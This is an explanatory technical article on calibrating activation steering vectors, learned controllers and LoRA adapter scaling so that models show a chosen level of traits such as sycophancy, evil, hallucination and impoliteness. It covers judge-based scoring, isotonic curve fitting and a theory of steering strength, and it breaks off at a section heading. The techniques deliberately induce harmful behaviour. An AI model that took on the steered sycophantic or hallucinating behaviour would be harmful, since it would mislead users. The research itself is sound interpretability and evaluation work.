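# Calibrating steering vectors and fine-tuning to a target level of behaviour

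## Doses, responses and target levels

In research on steering language models, calibration means measuring how strongly a model shows a behaviour at several settings of an intervention, then using the measurements to find the setting that produces a chosen level. The behaviour may be sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to invent facts. Two common interventions are steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it generates text, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the behaviour. Each has a strength setting, called the dose. Engineers cannot predict the level of behaviour from the dose alone. Raising a steering coefficient from 2 to 4 doubles the size of the added vector, but it may not double the sycophancy, and it may make the answers unreadable.

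### How a steering vector is built

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back, so the list is a running total, called the residual stream. Its values are called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which engineers add to the residual stream at a chosen layer.

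To find a vector for a trait, they compare activations with and without the trait. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needed only two contrasting prompts: run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract. But two prompts differ in more than the trait, and the accidental differences end up in the vector too. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair held the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. Since the question is identical, most of what the activations encode about it cancels. If hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations at the answer letter for pair i, the vector is the mean difference over all N pairs:

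v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Steering then replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative one away from it. Panickssery and colleagues asked a small Llama 2 model what it thought of eating only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector at coefficient 2, the model called this a great idea; at −2 it politely declined to recommend the diet.

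According to the overview in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), other methods for creating steering vectors differ mainly in the number of contrasting examples, the layer and token position where activations are read, and whether a further linear transformation follows. The coefficient has the same role in most of them.

### Fine-tuning as a dose

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, instead of its activations. The obvious dose is the number of training steps. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at intervals during the run, and they can load and test each one as a separate dose.

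Full copies of a large model take up a lot of space, which is one reason much of this work uses LoRA adapters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weight matrix W₀ and trained only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to it. A layer that used to compute W₀x from its input x now computes W₀x + BAx. For GPT-3, whose full checkpoint takes 350 gigabytes, one such adapter took 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so at step 0 the adapted model is exactly the original one and the dose is zero. (Hu and colleagues also use the letter α, but for a training constant unrelated to the steering coefficient.) Keeping many checkpoints of this size takes little storage, and *Fusian* (2026), a method for setting personality scores, draws on a library of adapters from a single training run.

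An adapter also has a second dose, the number by which engineers multiply the finished product BA before adding it. Changing this number requires no retraining. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) applied finished adapters at scales of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and picked a scale for each using separate calibration data. Of 24 checkpoints, 17 kept the full scale and the other seven did better with a smaller one, by the study's rule.

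In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write steering and adapter scaling in the same form, with a single multiplier m. Steering adds mv to a layer's output, and a scaled adapter adds mBAx. The adapter scale is therefore a dose in the same sense as the steering coefficient, except that the steering vector v is the same for every input, while the adapter's contribution depends on the input x and varies from token to token. Training steps are a less precise measure of dose than either, because the same number of steps at a different learning rate produces different weights.

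### Scoring the behaviour

The response is the trait score, which measures how strongly the behaviour appears in the output. Some studies take it from questionnaires or multiple-choice items. For free text, researchers usually give a second language model, the judge, the question, the answer and a written rubric, and the judge returns a number. Panickssery and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 10. A scale from 0 to 100 is now common, and *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for seven traits, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

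Researchers usually calculate the score from the probabilities that the judge, a language model, assigns to every possible next token. They average the candidate numbers, using these probabilities as weights. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the example of a judge that puts 60 percent on "30" and 40 percent on "40", which yields a score of 34. Jin and colleagues also divide by the total probability that falls on numbers. Suppose the judge puts 48 percent on "30", 32 percent on "40" and the rest on words. Without the division, the score would be 27.2, which would wrongly suggest that the answer showed less of the trait. Dividing by 0.8 gives 34. If less than a quarter of the probability falls on numbers, they treat the score as missing.

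A score obtained this way depends on the judge, the rubric and the type of test, so a target level means little unless the test is specified. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, use two judges from different model families. They average the changes each judge finds rather than the raw scores, to avoid assuming that the two scales match. Their scale is also reversed, with 0 for the strongest form of the bad behaviour and 100 for full alignment. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose coefficients on multiple-choice questions and then had a judge rate free answers from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the ratings rose with the coefficient, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08.

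A dose that ruins the text can still get a high trait score, so researchers also ask the judge for a separate coherence score. In the rubric that *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces, 0 means the text is not valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the answer shows a clear understanding of the question, even if it is completely wrong. A score of 100 also requires an answer free of hallucinations, which makes the rubric awkward to use when steering towards hallucination. *ORBIT* (2026) used an averaged-difference vector to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards humour and sycophancy at once, keeping the coefficient fixed and varying the injection layer. The trait score ranged from 0.7 to 6.1, but coherence fell to 50 at the layer with the highest trait score, so choosing a layer by trait score alone would have badly damaged the output.

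Once researchers have both scores, they can plot a response curve, which shows the average trait score at each dose over many questions and several sampled answers to each. A target on this curve applies to the average, so individual answers at the same dose can score well above or below it.

### Why equal coefficients are not equal doses

Even within one model, the same coefficient moves different traits by different amounts. Panickssery and colleagues found that in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a coefficient of 1 raised the probability of corrigible answers (those that accept correction by humans) from 0.57 to 0.83. The same coefficient on the sycophancy vector, which was meant to raise the probability of sycophantic answers, lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

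Coefficients are also hard to compare between models because activations differ in size. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the average length of the activation vector at a layer about halfway through each of four models. It was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B. Their steering vectors have length 1, so the coefficient equals the length of the added vector. A coefficient of 8 adds a vector 85 percent as long as the average activation in Llama, but only 2 percent as long in Gemma.

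The usual remedy is to state the dose as a relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations it joins:

relative strength = ‖αv‖ / r

Here r is the average activation length at that layer on unsteered text. Some studies use the length of each token's own activation instead. Others use units of quite different sizes, so a published coefficient is hard to reuse unless its unit is reported too. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model, one unit of dose is the length of the mean difference between frightening and neutral scenes. At the steered layers that difference measured 33 to 59, against activations of 244 to 391, so a "strength of 1" in activation units would have been about seven times as large. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) also divides by the length of the mean difference.

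Relative strength removes the crude mismatch between Llama and Gemma, but equal relative strengths do not always have equal effects on behaviour. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) holds that a relative coefficient has the same meaning at every layer and in every model, which is true only of the geometry. Bhandari and Wade's own figures show that the effect on behaviour varies. They steered all four models towards shorter reasoning, and the table gives the largest shortening they obtained in each model before the output collapsed. Dividing the coefficient by the activation size gives the relative strengths.

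| Model | Typical activation size | Coefficient | Relative strength | Shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 | 0.64 | about 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 | 0.38 | about 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −25 | 0.09 | about 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −160 | 0.40 | about 12% |

Mistral and Gemma were steered at nearly the same relative strength, but Mistral's reasoning shrank by more than twice as much as Gemma's. Qwen matched Gemma's result with less than a quarter of the relative strength. Each point is based on only about ten prompts per run, so the gap between 12 and 15 percent means little. The mismatch in dose is too large to be explained by the small sample.

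*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the final activation as the sum of the original activation, the steering vector v multiplied by its coefficient α, and everything that the later layers compute from the altered total. That last part is not proportional to α, and it depends on the model, the layer and the direction of v. Direction had a large effect in Raj's comparison of steering vectors with random vectors of the same length at the same coefficients. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, and the random vectors shifted it by 0.001.

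The effect of steering also depends on the layer where it is applied. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled the steering vector by the activation size at the steered layer, which kept its relative strength about equal between layers. In a 2-billion-parameter model, activation size grew from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, and the same settings destroyed coherence at layer 24. Raj also held relative strength constant, at 0.20, and measured how much steering one behaviour disturbed others. The average disturbance was about 0.036 roughly two-fifths of the way through the models, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths tested.

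A model's starting level of a trait also limits how much any dose can raise it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), steering raised anger and sycophancy substantially, but talkativeness had little room to rise because the model already showed it.

Normalisation is still a good way to choose a starting strength. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) steered models towards a topic through features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from the activations. They found a good strength on one model and rescaled it by the typical feature activation of each new model. This recovered at least 93 percent of the gain that an exhaustive search would have found. However, this method does not give the dose needed for a specific target, such as a sycophancy score of 40.

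### Reasons for fixing a level

One reason to target an exact level of behaviour is to run experiments. A study of how sycophancy affects people, for example, needs readable answers that agree with the same premise to different degrees, much as a drug trial needs several known doses. Jin and colleagues make this case, and their results show that the raw strength setting is a poor guide to the level of behaviour. Their method replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network that has its own strength setting. To target a sycophancy score of 40, they had to set it to 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.11 for Qwen3-8B and 0.30 for Gemma-3-4B.

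The other reason is to compare side effects fairly. If one method lowers a model's score on a mathematics test by five points and another lowers it by two, the second may have done less damage only because it hardly changed the behaviour. Bhandari and Wade therefore compare capability loss only after setting each version of a model to the same level of the steered behaviour.

Calibration takes four steps. Researchers first score the output at a range of doses. They then fit a curve to the scores and invert it to find the dose for their target level, provided that level lies within the range of scores they measured. Finally, they test that dose on held-out prompts.

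## Requesting a trait score from a steered model

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin and colleagues carried out all four steps of calibration on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Their system lets a user describe a trait in words and request a score between 0 and 100, then looks up the dose that should give the model's answers that score on average. The dose is a quantity called flow time, which is close but not identical to a steering coefficient. They tested seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, humour and apathy.

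### Flow time as a dose

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, designed the controller behind the system. It is a small network whose inputs are an activation and a written description of the trait. Its output is a velocity, a list of numbers that gives the direction and speed at which to move the activation. The controller moves the activation in three steps and computes a new velocity before each one. Flow time, T, sets the length of the steps:

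hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/3) · v(hₖ, kT/3, c), for k = 0, 1, 2

Here h₀ is the original activation, v is the velocity and c is the description. At T = 0 the activation does not change. If v were the same at every step, the three steps would add up to h₀ + Tv, which is ordinary steering with a coefficient of T. In practice v changes from step to step, so doubling T does not necessarily double the displacement.

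Jin and colleagues did not train the network to produce a particular trait score for each value of T. They trained it on answers that scored at least 50 for the trait. For each example they drew T at random between 0.5 and 2, and the answer to imitate was the same whatever T was. They therefore had to measure afterwards how much of the trait each value produced, and they did so up to T = 3. Earlier tests on Gemma-2 give some support for going beyond the training range, since controllers trained on the same range still worked at T = 4.

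### Measuring and fitting the curve

Each trait has 20 questions that tend to bring it out. Jin and colleagues sorted them and assigned them alternately to a calibration set and a test set, ten questions each. They then set T to 13 values, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, and generated ten answers to every question at every value. So each point on a trait's response curve is an average over 100 answers, and the whole curve uses 1,300 answers.

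The averages are still noisy, so a score can fall below the previous one by chance, although some drops are real. If the curve goes up and down, several doses can give the same score, so the curve has no unique inverse. To remove the drops, Jin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing sequence of values with the smallest sum of squared differences from the measured scores. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve.

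The usual algorithm is simple enough to do by hand. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, describe it for medical dose-finding. Start at the lowest dose and move up. When a score is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average. If the next score is lower than that average, include it in the average too, and continue until no score is lower than its predecessor. Suppose doses 0 to 5 give these scores:

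| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 10 | 22 | 41 | 37 | 63 | 70 |
| Fitted score | 10 | 22 | 39 | 39 | 63 | 70 |

The only reversal is the drop from 41 to 37, so both become 39. The next score, 63, is higher than 39, so the pooling stops there. Straight lines between the fitted points complete the curve.

### Inverting the curve

To find the dose for a requested score r, Jin and colleagues take the smallest dose at which the fitted curve ŝ reaches it:

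u*(r) = min { u : ŝ(u) ≥ r }

In the example, a target of 50 lies between the fitted scores at doses 3 and 4, which are 39 and 63. The target is 11 points above the lower score and the two scores are 24 points apart, so linear interpolation gives a dose of 3 + 11/24, or about 3.46. Targets of 5 and 80 are outside the range of fitted scores. Jin and colleagues mark such targets as unreachable before generating any test answers, rather than extrapolating.

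A target of 39 falls on the flat stretch, where every dose from 2 to 3 gives a fitted score of 39. The rule picks 2, the smallest, which is sensible because larger doses tend to do more damage to the text. But this makes the inverse jump. A target of 39.5 needs a dose of about 3.02, so raising the target by half a point raises the dose by about one unit. The only reason for the jump is a four-point reversal that may have been noise.

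Oron and Flournoy object to these flat stretches because dose researchers usually assume that the response keeps rising. Their centred version of the method replaces the two pooled points with a single point at the average dose, here a score of 39 at dose 2.5. The dose for a target of 39 is then 2.5, and the dose for a target of 50 is 2.5 + 1.5 × 11/24, or about 3.19 instead of 3.46. They compared the two methods in simulations with five doses and yes-or-no outcomes. On smooth, steadily rising curves, centring reduced the squared error of the chosen dose by 40 to 49 percent whenever the methods disagreed. On curves with real steps, it made the estimates of the response worse. A steered model's response can really level off, so neither method is always safe, and extra measurements around the flat stretch would settle the matter better than either.

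### From score error to dose error

The measured scores contain error, and the inversion passes it on to the dose. Suppose that near the target the fitted curve is too high by e points. The chosen dose then gives a true score of r − e instead of r. To make up the missing e points, the dose would have to move by about e divided by the local slope of the curve:

error in dose ≈ error in score / slope

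In the example, the slope at a target of 50 is 24 points per unit of dose, so a 5-point error in the fitted score puts the dose off by about 0.21. At a target of 65 the slope is only 7, and the same error puts the dose off by about 0.71. On the flat stretch the formula fails because it divides by a slope of zero. Oron and Flournoy use the same division to turn a confidence interval for the response into one for the dose. When the slope is zero, they use an average slope over a wider range of doses.

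In *Persona Dosing*, the slope of trait score against flow time differs by a factor of ten within one model. For sycophancy in Llama, targets of 60 and 80 required flow times of 0.54 and 0.74, a slope of about 103 points per unit. For apathy, targets of 40 and 60 required 0.77 and 2.86, an average slope of about 10. A 5-point error in the score therefore corresponds to about 0.05 units of flow time for sycophancy and about 0.5 for apathy.

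When the slope is shallow, the realised score still misses the target by about e points, because the score hardly changes over the range of doses in question. But coherence may change a good deal over that range. Anyone who reports the dose as a result, for example to claim that one trait needs twice as much steering as another, should also give its uncertainty.

### Requested and realised scores

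With the doses fixed, Jin and colleagues generated ten answers to each of the ten test questions. They requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each of the seven traits, or 28 targets per model. The error for each target is the absolute difference between the requested score and the average score on the test questions. The table shows the average error over the reachable targets and the number of these with an average coherence score of at least 75.

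| Model | Reachable targets | Average error | 95% interval | Reachable and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 5.4 to 8.5 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 5.5 to 11.1 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 4.1 to 8.7 | 13 |

Sycophancy in Qwen is one of the better cases. Requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Jin and colleagues illustrate such differences with answers from a later version of the Qwen controller to a leading question about modern architecture lacking charm. At a request of 20, the model called the question "a nuanced one". At 80, it opened with "Oh, absolutely!" and agreed emphatically. The targets apply to averages, so individual answers can miss them, and these two scored 0 and 84.

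Llama's worst miss was on hallucination, where a target of 20 produced a score of 38.3. Doubling the target to 40 raised the score by only 8 points, to 46.1. The flow time for the lower target was 0.12, so the controller was hardly steering, and the most likely explanation is that the test questions elicit more hallucination than the calibration questions. The misses persisted after further training, which supports this explanation. Llama still overshot the target of 20, scoring 32.0, and Qwen fell short of a hallucination target of 80 by 15.5 points, compared with 18.7 before. With only ten questions in each half, differences between prompts can easily shift a whole curve.

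A second pattern in Llama's errors is that apathy, humour, impoliteness and sycophancy all scored only 9 to 11 at a target of 20. Interpolation could cause this. If the true curve starts nearly flat and then rises sharply, a straight line between two tested doses lies above it, so the dose read off that line is too small. The spacing of the doses makes this worse, because 18 of the 22 flow times chosen for Llama are below 1 but only five of the 13 tested values lie between 0 and 1. Moving some measurements from the upper end of the range to the lower end would give closer spacing there without increasing the total number.

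Another way to get more measurements where they matter is to search for each target separately. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, did this for attitudes to risk in Llama-3.3-70B. They offered the model a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of winning n tokens. They measured the switching point, the value of n at which the model gambles half the time. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would switch at 100. They tried a coarse set of steering strengths, found two whose switching points bracketed the target, and kept halving the interval between them until the measured switching point was within a fixed tolerance of the target.

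A search of this kind takes measurements close to the target, but every new target needs another search, whereas a fitted curve covers all targets in its range. Stopping the search when one result lands near the target also favours lucky measurements, so fresh answers may score further away. Fan and colleagues also set targets for creativity. The achieved scores rose with the target, from about 3.7 to 8.3, but fell increasingly short of it at the upper end.

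### Comparing errors over different targets

A calibrated steering vector can serve the same kind of request. Jin and colleagues tested this on Qwen with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the averaged-difference vector of Panickssery and colleagues. They measured its response at 13 coefficients from 0 to 6, fitted and inverted the curve in the same way, and used the same questions. They compared CAA with the further-trained version of the learned controller on four targets each for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. CAA could reach 9 of the 12 targets, with an average error of 8.2, and the controller could reach 11, with an average error of 6.2. The controller could not reach hallucination at 20 because the unsteered model already scored higher.

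The controller's average error is also two points lower, but the two averages cover different sets of targets, so they don't establish which is more accurate. For example, the controller's two largest errors were 15.5 points for hallucination at 80 and 10.6 for evil at 80. If it had been unable to reach these targets, the average would have left them out and fallen from 6.2 to 4.7, although the controller would have been no more accurate on any target and less useful overall.

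The same problem affects the comparison between models. All three models can reach 11 of the targets. On those, the published errors average 6.4 points for Llama, 5.6 for Qwen and 4.6 for Gemma. Gemma still has the lowest average error, but Qwen, which was slightly behind Llama in the full results, is now ahead of Llama.

To compare the two methods fairly, Jin and colleagues took 17 targets that both could reach in Llama and had three other judge models score the answers. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the controller's average error was 1.2 points lower than CAA's, with an interval from 4.5 points lower to 0.9 higher. The intervals for the other two judges also included zero. However, all three judges rated the controller's answers as more coherent than CAA's, by 12 to 16 points.

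The controller has therefore not been shown to hit targets more accurately than a plain steering vector. Its answers do stay readable at higher trait scores, but this advantage depends on the trait. Jin and colleagues compared the highest trait scores that each method reached in Qwen while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Over the three traits, the controller averaged 82.3 and CAA 64.0. The whole difference comes from the evil trait, where the controller reached 71.5 and CAA 3.3. CAA scored higher for sycophancy and hallucination.

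### Rechecking coherence on the test questions

The dose formula does not include coherence. With a humour target of 80, Llama scored 79.3, but its coherence score was 68.4. Coherence also fell below 75 for impoliteness at 80 and apathy at 60 in Llama, and for humour at 80 in Gemma. All four would count as successes if judged only by targeting error.

Checking coherence during calibration helps, but it doesn't guarantee coherent answers to new questions. In a separate experiment on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, Jin and colleagues chose the dose with the highest score for each trait among those with an average coherence of at least 75 on the calibration questions. On the test questions, coherence stayed above 75 for all three traits in Gemma, for two in Qwen and for only one in Llama.

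This is to be expected, because the strongest dose that passes a limit usually only just passes it and can easily fail it on new questions. Researchers who need a coherence of 75 would do better to require a higher value during calibration, and they still have to measure coherence again on the test questions.

### Recalibrating after an update

A response curve describes only one controller. Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further without changing the language model, then measured the curves again. The table gives the flow times for sycophancy and the resulting scores on the test questions.

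| Requested score | Flow time before | Score before | Flow time after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 0.30 | 13.4 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 | 0.63 | 31.4 |
| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 | 0.87 | 60.4 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 | 1.18 | 80.6 |

The realised scores are similar, but the flow times used to reach them differ. The setting for a target of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues did not run the updated controller at the old settings, but the new curve gives a good estimate of the result. For this trait, as for evil and hallucination, the old setting for 60 is higher than the new setting for 80. On the calibration questions, someone who updated the controller but kept the old setting for 60 would therefore have got a fitted score of at least 80 on all three traits, overshooting by 20 points or more.

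No fixed correction would have prevented this, because the settings changed by different amounts when Jin and colleagues continued training the Llama controller. The sycophancy setting for a score of 60 rose from 0.54 to 0.61, while the hallucination setting for a score of 80 rose from 0.83 to 2.09. Some of these changes may be noise, especially where the curve is shallow and a small change in score requires a large change in the setting. Measuring new curves for three traits took only 1,170 answers, with three answers per question instead of ten.

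### Uncertainty outside the intervals

The intervals in the results table come from a bootstrap. Jin and colleagues drew ten questions at random from each trait's ten test questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average error. They did this 2,000 times. The reported errors all lie near the lower end of their intervals. For Qwen, the error is 6.2 and the interval runs from 5.5 to 11.1. This happens because resampling adds noise to each average score, and since an absolute error cannot be negative, the noise raises the error more often than it lowers it.

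Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test sets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 right-or-wrong questions. For small sets, the interval contained the true accuracy much less often than its stated confidence level. *Persona Dosing* scores traits from 0 to 100 and pools several traits in each interval, so the shortfall there may be different. But it uses ten questions per trait, which is well within the range where Bowyer and colleagues found the method unreliable.

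The resampling also leaves out several sources of error. It keeps the chosen doses fixed, although a different set of ten calibration questions would have led to other doses. It also keeps the controller fixed, although a second training run would have produced a somewhat different one. Finally, it doesn't account for errors in the judge's scores.

The judge may be the most serious omission for anyone who wants to reuse a calibration later. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark essays and compared older and newer versions of the same models. Severity differed between versions in all five comparisons, by as much as 133 points on essays marked out of 1,000. On a 100-point trait scale, the largest difference would be about 13 points, twice the average targeting error in Qwen. Marking essays is a different task from scoring sycophancy, so the exact figure does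 not apply to trait scores.

A larger or newer judge is not necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) replaced judges with larger or more recent models. Only one step between neighbouring models gave a robust improvement, the one from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

A change in the judge's severity does more harm to a target such as 60 than to a comparison of two methods. The target's meaning depends on the scale, whereas a harsher judge lowers the scores of both methods. Sunkavalli recommends fixing the judge's version and having it rescore the same set of texts at regular intervals. In that study, a check with 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. For a calibrated model, this set can be the answers from the calibration run. If researchers keep those answers, they can have a new judge rescore them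 and refit the curve without generating new text.

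## Why response curves level off, peak or reverse

Isotonic regression, which Jin and colleagues used to fit their curves, assumes that the average trait score never falls as the dose rises. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* explains mathematically when this should hold. In a simplified model, as the steering coefficient increases, the total probability of the words that express a trait rises along an S-shaped curve, but most individual words become more likely and then less likely. Real models show both patterns, and at high doses they also break down in ways that the simplified model leaves out.

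### A simplified model of steering

The simplified model gives each context (the text so far) its own list of numbers h, which can take any values. A single matrix W turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. To get probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. The model has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation. Steering adds αv to h, where v is the usual mean difference, so every logit changes in proportion to α.

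The theory also needs some assumptions about the data and training. A concept is a set of tokens, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token's probability depends only on whether the context belongs to the same concept, and is higher when it does. Training is perfect, so the model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly. Perfect training is attainable in such a small model, where a test run reached a loss of 1.3318 and the lowest possible value was about 1.3317. The assumptions about concepts are much less realistic, because real texts mix concepts and a behaviour like sycophancy can't be defined by a list of words.

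Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by an exponential factor and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1:

p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p₀(z′) e^{αM(z′)}

Here p₀ is the unsteered probability. M(z) is the token's log-odds, its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability in contexts without it. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The slope of a token's probability is

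dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own log-odds are above this average. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average rises with the dose and eventually overtakes almost every token. From then on, that token loses probability. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds of all keep rising. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at lower doses than tokens inside it, so over some range of doses the unrelated words are fading while most of the target words are still gaining.

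The total probability P of the target concept behaves differently:

dP/dα = P(1 − P) · (M̄_in − M̄_out)

The last factor, the difference between the average log-odds inside and outside the concept, is always positive, so P always rises. The product P(1 − P) is small when P is near 0 or 1, so the curve rises slowly at first, then steepens, then levels off as P approaches 1.

### A worked example with three tokens

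Suppose a model can continue "Today I feel" with only one of three words. The logits are 2α for "ecstatic", 2 + α for "happy" and 3 for "busy". The target concept is joy, which covers "ecstatic" and "happy".

| α | ecstatic | happy | busy | joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
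| 3 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At low doses, "happy" gains probability from "busy". At higher doses, it loses probability to "ecstatic", because each unit of α raises the logit of "ecstatic" by 2, "happy" by 1 and "busy" by 0. The probability of "happy" peaks when the average of these increases, weighted by the words' probabilities, reaches 1. This happens at α = 1.5, where "ecstatic" and "busy" are equally likely.

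The probability of "happy" is 0.42 at doses of both 1 and 2. The probabilities at doses of 0 and 3 also equal each other, so a researcher who counted only this word and tested only 0 and 3 would conclude that steering had no effect. By contrast, each level of the total for joy corresponds to a single dose.

Whether a response curve levels off or peaks therefore depends partly on what the researcher counts. A narrow measure of a trait is more likely to peak than a broad one. Scores on a rubric that rewards a moderate form of a trait, such as polite agreement, could peak as "happy" does if stronger steering replaces it with flattery.

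### The cost of small and very large doses

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For small doses, the theory gives

increase in loss ≈ ½ V α²

where V is the variance of the log-odds under the unsteered model, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model, being perfectly trained, already sits at the lowest possible loss.

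Near α = 0, the probability of the target concept changes roughly in proportion to α, while the extra loss grows roughly with α². Halving a small dose therefore roughly halves the effect but cuts the extra loss to about a quarter. In the three-token example, the loss rises by 0.04 at α = 0.5, 0.18 at α = 1 and 0.85 at α = 2. Two doses raise the probability of "happy" to 0.42, but the extra loss is nearly five times as large at the higher dose.

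At very large doses the simplified model is a poor guide, because its logits grow without limit. A real transformer normalises the residual stream before computing the logits, which means that it rescales the activations to a standard size. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, only its direction survives:

logits → W · norm(v)

The prompt no longer appears in this formula, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. The loss and the trait score must therefore both level off. A flat stretch at the top of a sweep may mean that the model's output no longer depends on the prompt, so settings in that range are not necessarily safe to use.

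### Tests on eleven models

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* also reports experiments on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts, including evil, joy and sycophancy. The predictions about single tokens held up well. For a fixed prompt, the plots show the eight tokens that were most likely at a coefficient of 200. Most rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. Choosing tokens that are still likely at such a large coefficient makes peaks harder to find, so the result is more convincing. The predictions about loss also held in all the models, on a million tokens of web text. The loss curve was U-shaped around zero and flat at large coefficients.

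The predicted S-shaped concept curve had more exceptions, though according to the appendix the prediction held more often than not. At each dose, the models generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B was used to classify whether each one expressed the concept. Curves for joy were cleaner than curves for lying, and steering at early layers gave erratic results. In some cases the most likely token over part of the range was a dash or a full stop, which made the concept's words less likely.

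Some reversals came from the judge instead of the steered model. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. During the first rise the model produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A revised judge prompt with examples of such near misses removed most of the early rise. It helps to read some answers from both sides of a dip before concluding that the behaviour has reversed.

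The judge in these tests accepted a single related word, even in text that made no sense. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) instead had GPT-4.1 rate whole answers from 0 to 100. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence fell throughout and approached zero. For most behaviours, the overall slope of the trait score across the sweep was negative, even though the vector pointed towards the trait. A few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

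These results are consistent with the S-shaped curve, which describes the probability of words, not the quality of an answer. A model that repeats "ecstatic" two hundred times assigns a very high probability to joyful words, but a judge may not rate its answer as joyful.

The peak's position can also depend on how the vector was made. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at lower coefficients than vectors built from many. Rebuilding a vector with more data is therefore another reason to recalibrate.

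### Five traits in a tool-using agent

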